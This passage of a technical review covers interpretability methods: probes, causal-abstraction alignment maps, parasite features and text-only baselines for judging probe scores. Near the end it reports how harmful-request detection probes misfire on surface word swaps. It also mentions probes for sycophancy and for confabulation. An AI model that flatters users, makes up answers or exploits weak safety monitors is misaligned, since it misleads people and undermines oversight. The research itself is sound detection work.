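V-information is defined only in terms of the property, the representation and the observer, so it doesn't account for what the network does next. If the layer after encoder B multiplies the first number by zero, a linear probe can still get the full bit about the part of speech from the encoder, but nothing later in the network depends on that number.

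*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three requirements for saying that part of a system represents a property in a given task. The part must have information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first requirement.

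Pimentel and colleagues defend probes by pointing out that what a component could extract is an upper limit on what it does extract. So if a well-trained probe with the component's own architecture can't predict a property, the component probably can't use it either. If the probe can predict the property, that shows only that the component could use it.

Researchers test whether a network uses a property by changing a representation and seeing how the output changes. In one framework for such tests, causal abstraction, the researcher proposes an algorithm and checks whether the network responds to changes as the algorithm would. For example, a language model might complete "Ann and Ben had lunch, and Ben gave a coin to" with "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and outputs the other person's name.

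To test this, the researcher also runs the model on a sentence in which the first person is the giver. The researcher then takes the part of the representation that supposedly stores the variable and copies it from this run into the first one. If the model implements the algorithm, its answer should change from "Ann" to "Ben".

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first transform the vector with an invertible function called an alignment map. They swap some of the resulting coordinates between the runs and then apply the inverse. They train the map to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's, and report the percentage of test examples on which the two match, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

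### Matching a network to any algorithm

The alignment map raises the same problem as the choice of probe. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any invertible map, they can match any network perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The theorem has five conditions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
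2. Every layer is injective.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one vector that produces it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each of the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The proof relies mainly on conditions 2 and 3. Because every input has its own vector, a map can identify the input and write the algorithm's variable into a separate coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map can return a vector that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. The theorem therefore depends on the same premise as the data-processing argument, which is that the representation keeps every input distinct. Given that premise, a powerful enough probe can read any property from the representation, and a powerful enough map can make it appear to implement any algorithm.

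Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such maps can be learned. In one experiment, small networks received two pairs of vectors and had to output true if the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither, and false otherwise. One proposed algorithm checked each pair separately and then compared the results. With linear maps, the algorithm matched the network much less closely in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest where the network computes the equalities. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Nonlinear maps reached over 80% accuracy even in networks with random weights.

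Another experiment used the giving task with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, but nonlinear maps still aligned them with the algorithm. Alignment accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. These models don't meet condition 5, so perfect alignment is possible even for networks that the theorem doesn't cover. Probes also score highly on untrained networks, but the consequence is worse here because alignment tests were supposed to show what a network actually does.

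The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map matched it almost perfectly throughout training, and even before the first step. A linear map came close only at the end, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own. This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that intuition. They call the problem a dilemma because linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps can find variables that it doesn't use.

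The theorem guarantees that a map exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn it. For the equality task, one proposed algorithm copied the first vector before computing the answer. Even nonlinear maps matched this algorithm only about half the time, probably because the maps were too small. In the giving task, maps trained on sentences with one set of names did poorly on sentences with other names.

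### Replies and the limits of linear maps

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose definition of implementation, ordinary physical objects implement almost any computation. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm matched to it in this way, because the map in principle allows a researcher to control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they don't think every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour.

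Geiger, Harding and Icard think a good explanation should usually predict what the network will do with new inputs. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes are the same and whether two faces have the same expression, and then compare the two answers. If the child has learned a general algorithm, the algorithm should also work with arrows that point up or down. They also cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as prices in another currency. By this standard, the maps that failed with new names are poor explanations. Geiger, Harding and Icard don't recommend one family of maps for all cases, because they expect the right restrictions to depend on the system and the task.

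Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an extra neuron, u, that is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. No later part of the model uses this neuron. Another direction, v, does affect the output. Suppose the next verb is singular if v is negative and plural if v is positive. All the test sentences have singular subjects, so let v = −1 for all of them.

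The following alignment map is linear and invertible:

φ(u, v) = (u, v − 2u), with inverse φ⁻¹(a, b) = (a, b + 2a).

For "the man", (u, v) is (−1, −1), and the map gives (−1, 1). Replacing the first coordinate with the one for "the woman" gives (1, 1), which the inverse turns into (1, 3). Now v is positive, so the model produces a plural verb. The test suggests that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural, but only the map connects the two.

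The 2026 paper calls such a connection a parasite feature. It proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs by some feature, another direction controls the output, and the groups of inputs are far enough apart. Under stricter conditions, even a rotation is enough. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), for example, already uses general invertible linear maps.

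The researchers found parasite features in real models. In Pythia-1B, they trained a map that rotated the vector and then applied a linear function to two of its coordinates. Swapping one coordinate between sentences with masculine and feminine subjects changed whether the model favoured singular or plural verbs. Nobody would propose that verb number in English depends on the subject's gender, so this result is unlikely to mislead anyone.

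Their second example is more plausible. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and other researchers had suggested that it might store whether to carry a one. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded. Switching off the supposed carry in 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. But when the researchers removed the two directions the map had found, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with no change from 99.1% when they removed two random directions. The model therefore seems to barely need these directions for addition, although language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

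The geometry also suggested that the researchers had not found a representation of the carry that the model itself used. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. The researchers also tested subject-verb agreement, which Pythia-1B does handle correctly. There, a single direction could both separate singular from plural subjects and change the verb.

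A similar dispute arose earlier over interventions that rely on directions the model normally ignores. Makelov and colleagues called the results illusions, while Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions isn't necessarily a mistake. Sutter and colleagues argue that parasite features are misleading because they join two causally unrelated directions, even if the model uses each of them for something else. They suspect probes could have the same problem. If a probe's direction affected an unrelated output, moving a vector along it would make the property the probe was trained to detect appear to control that output.

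Parasite features also show that Geiger, Harding and Icard's standard needs demanding tests. The gender and carry maps both worked on test examples outside their training data, so success on new examples of the same kind can't rule out a parasite.

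## Comparing a probe's score with what the input text alone predicts

Garg places probe scores on a scale. The top is the upper limit that the data-processing inequality sets, and the bottom is the score that someone could get from a simple description of the input, such as its spelling, without using the network. A probe's score is evidence about the network only if it is above the bottom.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

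Many of the properties that Garg considers are numbers, such as a city's latitude. The score for these is R², the share of the variation in the property that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. (The R in this standard name has nothing to do with the representation R.)

Let S be the full input and O a restricted description of it, which the researcher declares in advance. The floor is the best R² that any predictor can reach from O, and the ceiling is the best that any predictor can reach from S:

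floor = 1 − E[Var(T|O)] / Var(T)
ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T|S)] / Var(T).

Here Var(T|O) is the variance that remains in the property T for someone who knows O. No probe can beat the ceiling, because the network computes its representation from S alone. A bad probe can score below the floor.

Garg calls the gap between floor and ceiling the headroom, and reads a score as a share of it:

share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

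A probe score of 0.6 covers half the distance from floor to ceiling if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.7, but all of it if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.6. The most similar earlier method, Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing, does not include a ceiling.

### A test with a known floor and ceiling

Garg tested the scale on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, the statistical method for combining several studies of the same question. Each of 32 simulated studies reports an estimate of an effect and a sampling variance σᵢ², which measures the chance error to expect in that estimate. The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance τ² that the network never receives. The best weight for a study is

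wᵢ = 1/(σᵢ² + τ²),

so a network that combines the studies well has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter.

The probes predicted the logarithm of the total weight. O contained only the sampling variances, while S also contained the estimates, so the headroom was what the estimates add by revealing τ². Because Garg wrote the simulation, Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly instead of estimating them with fitted predictors.

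Garg then gave the trained networks noisier studies. Sampling error made up 71% of a typical study's variance, up from 31%. The table shows the results for the largest network, which has about 794,000 parameters.

| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Probe's score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom | 78% | 82% |

The shares are (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) ≈ 0.78 and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) ≈ 0.82.

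The drop from 0.64 to 0.40 is not evidence that the representation was damaged, because the ceiling fell even further. The noisier data contain less information about the total weight, and the probe recovered about the same share of what was left. Probes for τ² itself showed the same pattern. Their score fell from 0.64 to 0.34, while the share went from 84% to 85%. Conditional probing would have missed this, because it measures only the gain from adding the network's vectors to the sampling variances. That gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, and without a ceiling there is no way to tell why.

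The network got worse at its own task. On the original data its error was 3% above that of a predictor that knows τ², and on the noisier data it was about twice as high. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the network has to infer τ², but Garg didn't calculate how much. The stable share therefore shows that a probe could still find the information, but it doesn't show that the network still weighted the studies well.

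The share also depends on the type of decoder, the model that makes the predictions. The 78% figure compares the best of several decoders with the exact ceiling. When Garg used linear decoders for everything, the ceiling on the original data was only 0.63, and the share was 95%.

### How headroom disappears

A probe can't show much when there is little headroom, and Garg identifies two ways to lose it.

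The property may stop depending on the hidden quantity. For example, if a study's sampling variance is 0.1, its weight falls from 10 to 1.7 as τ² rises from 0 to 0.5. If the sampling variance is 10, the weight falls only from 0.1 to 0.095, so the sampling variance alone nearly determines the weight, and the floor rises towards the ceiling.

Alternatively, the input may no longer be enough to estimate the hidden quantity. If chance error is much larger than the real differences between studies, the scatter of the estimates no longer indicates the size of τ². The ceiling then falls towards the floor, however strongly the weights depend on τ².

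Garg proves a bound for each case. If Z is the hidden quantity, then

headroom ≤ E[L² Var(Z|O)] / Var(T),
headroom ≤ M² I(Z;S|O) / (2 Var(T)),

where L is the most that T can change per unit of Z for a given O, M is the widest range over which Z can move T, and the mutual information is in nats. The second bound gives mutual information a practical role in probing. If the input has no information about Z beyond what O has, no probe can show that the network inferred Z.

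In the meta-analysis test, the floor rose by 0.08 and the ceiling fell by 0.36, so the headroom shrank mostly because the estimates contained less information about τ².

Headroom also differs between real datasets. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, for a similar measure of precision, using measurement depth as O. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but the floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the shares were close, at 57% and 52%.

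### Four published studies

Garg also re-examined four well-known claims about what language models represent. Here O is a surface description of the input: letter sequences from a name, word and letter sequences from a statement or conversation, or a summary of the moves in a game. Garg trained decoders on these descriptions and compared their scores with the probes' scores. The table uses R² for coordinates and accuracy for everything else, both with a maximum of 1.

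| Property | Text-only floor | Probe's score | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 70% |
| Coordinates of US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Coordinates of New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | −17% |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
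| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11% |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 27% |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −24% |

(Shares use unrounded scores. The place scores are for Llama-2-7B, and the Othello scores are for linear probes.)

The coordinates come from *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, in which Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on Llama-2's vectors for place names. Their result holds up for the world and the United States, but not for New York City, where names often include a borough or a number. Even the probe on the much larger Llama-2-70B scored only 0.36 there, within the floor's margin of error. Their probes for dates, again with Llama-2-70B, recovered 54% of the headroom for news headlines, 58% for historical figures and 86% for works of entertainment.

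In Othello, placing a disc flips any opposing discs trapped between it and another of the player's discs. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves and reported in 2022 that its vectors represent the board. Garg's floor, which records who placed each disc but ignores all flips, gets 80% of squares right. A linear probe for a disc's colour does worse than this floor. A nonlinear probe gets 89% right, closing 45% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy.

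The linear probe does far better when discs are labelled by whether they belong to the player to move than when they are labelled by colour. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, so an ideal observer would do equally well with both. The conversion requires the same kind of comparison that the linear probe failed to make on encoder A in the four-sentence example. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player to move is white.

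Marks and Tegmark argued that language models represent the truth of a statement along a single direction. In most of their datasets, wording alone is nearly useless for predicting whether a statement is true, but in two datasets that compare numbers, it gives 97–99% accuracy. A probe's high score within those two datasets is therefore little evidence that the model represents truth. But probes trained on both datasets were 97% accurate on translations between Spanish and English, where wording cues learned from the same two datasets gave 49%.

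Other transfers failed. A probe trained on statements about cities and tested on negated versions of them got 75% right with Llama-2-13B and 37% with Llama-2-70B. In both transfers that worked well, the training data included a kind of statement and its opposite, such as "larger than" and "smaller than". The claim holds in those two cases because the probes scored higher than the text alone predicts, but a probe trained on one kind of statement may learn something other than truth.

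The claim about users has the least support in this comparison. Chen and colleagues probed Llama-2-Chat for the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of the person it was talking to. Their conversations came from language models playing users with given attributes, and the wording alone predicts those attributes with 92–98% accuracy. The probes scored 94–98%, within the margin of error of the text-only score for all four attributes. These conversations therefore can't settle whether the model represents its user, because the text-only scores leave only 2 to 8 percentage points for a probe to gain.

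### What a text-only floor measures

The floors in these four studies differ in kind from the one in the meta-analysis test. In that test, O left out the estimates, so even an ideal observer would do worse with O than with S. But the letter sequences in a place name usually determine the name, so an ideal observer could predict the location equally well from the sequences or the name, and the exact headroom would be close to zero.

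As Garg acknowledges, a text-only floor measures what a particular decoder can learn from the surface description with the training examples available. The probe's margin over this floor is what the network contributes through its computation or knowledge from its training. The comparison is therefore useful for judging probes, but it still requires choosing an observer, as V-information and Bayesian mutual information do.

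Changing the description O can change whether a probe scores above or below the floor. If O contains only an Othello square's position and the move number, the floor is 0.62, and the linear probe for colour recovers 33% of the headroom instead of −30%.

A text-only classifier's score also depends on how much data it is trained on. Lee and Kondor trained a classifier on word counts to detect toxic text. Its probability of ranking a random toxic text above a random harmless one was 0.84 with 500 labelled examples and 0.90 with about 5,000. Simpler representations of the text sometimes predict better than more sophisticated ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) tested how well text alone predicts which of six levels of thinking a question requires. Word counts gave 73% accuracy, and vectors from a model that represents whole sentences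 gave 62%.

One precaution is to try several descriptions of the input text and compare the probe with the one that predicts best. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this with single words, word pairs, letter sequences and prompt length. *Represented but misread* (2026) also includes a baseline that averages the network's input vectors before any layer has processed them.

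For place coordinates, a stronger baseline changes the comparison considerably. Gurnee and Tegmark had set aside earlier results with word vectors because those results covered only a few hundred well-known cities and showed fairly weak correlations. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried such vectors on Gurnee and Tegmark's list of 39,585 places. These vectors reflect which words tend to occur near each other. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50–0.59, slightly below the score from Garg's letter sequences.

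Barenholtz then used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name. On the places that have such a vector, the article vectors scored 0.79 and Llama-2-7B about 0.89. With 0.79 as the baseline, Llama-2-7B closes about half of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, down from 70%. The article vectors have an unfair advantage, because someone has already picked out the right place. Llama-2-7B's predictions were also much more precise, with a median error of 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors.

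A high R² also doesn't require a map. Barenholtz found that guessing the average coordinates of each place's country gives an R² of 0.96–0.97. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.35, though that was well above the 0.06 for one set of averaged word vectors. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation for the success of word vectors. How often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places, and models that learn from such counts arrange places so that linear probes can recover their coordinates.

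The ceiling is also uncertain for three of the four studies, where Garg set it to 1 without estimating it. Othello's ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. A lower true ceiling would raise any positive share and a higher floor would lower it, so Garg treats these shares as approximate.

### Other comparisons with text-only baselines

Text-only baselines have also nearly matched the accuracy of probes that detect harmful requests. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that such probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, while simple classifiers that count words and short word sequences mostly exceeded 95%.

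Similar scores don't prove that a probe relies on wording, so Wang and colleagues tested this directly. They made harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8–37% of the new requests as harmless. When Wang and colleagues also rephrased requests from two of the datasets, accuracy rose to 83–100%.

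*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) probed for responses that flatter or give in to the user. A classifier given only the words of the response came within 0.01–0.08 of the probes' ranking scores, where 1 is perfect.

Probes have a clearer advantage when wording is misleading. Lee and Kondor report a score of 0.97 for predicting sentiment from a network's vectors and 0.83 for predicting it from word counts, which can't easily capture phrases such as "not bad". *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict three labels for the capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with deceptive wording, the probes got all three labels right 60% of the time, compared with 36–39% for three text-only baselines.

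The text-only baseline has to be given all the text the network has processed. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision to intervene beat a text-only classifier modestly before the model wrote out its reasoning and substantially afterwards. The classifier was given only the prompt, so some of the probes' later advantage may come from words in the reasoning that a classifier could also have used.

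Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with the best of four baselines that used only the question. The probes took as input a model's last vector before it began to answer. On Qwen3-1.7B, they beat the best baseline by about 3 percentage points or less at predicting whether the answer would be correct, a margin within the variation between test splits. The margin was 7.4 points for predicting whether the model would refuse or make up a wrong answer.

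Kazei had the models always choose the most likely next word, so the question determines the answer. An ideal observer could predict every refusal by running the model, and the 7.4-point advantage measures how much easier the vectors make that prediction for a linear probe. The advantage varies between networks. On two other sets of questions, probes on Llama 3.2 3B beat the baselines by 21 to 25 points at predicting correct answers, while on one of those sets probes on Qwen3-1.7B beat them by only 4.4 points.

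Even if a probe scores higher than the input text alone predicts, that doesn't show that the network uses the property. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found that the accuracy of syntax probes doesn't explain how well models do on tests of syntax. To test for use, Kazei moved Qwen3-1.7B's vectors along the direction that a probe had found for refusals. Among 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the share of answers that opened like a refusal rose from 10% to 97%. Only 30% became actual refusals, because the model often went on to answer anyway.
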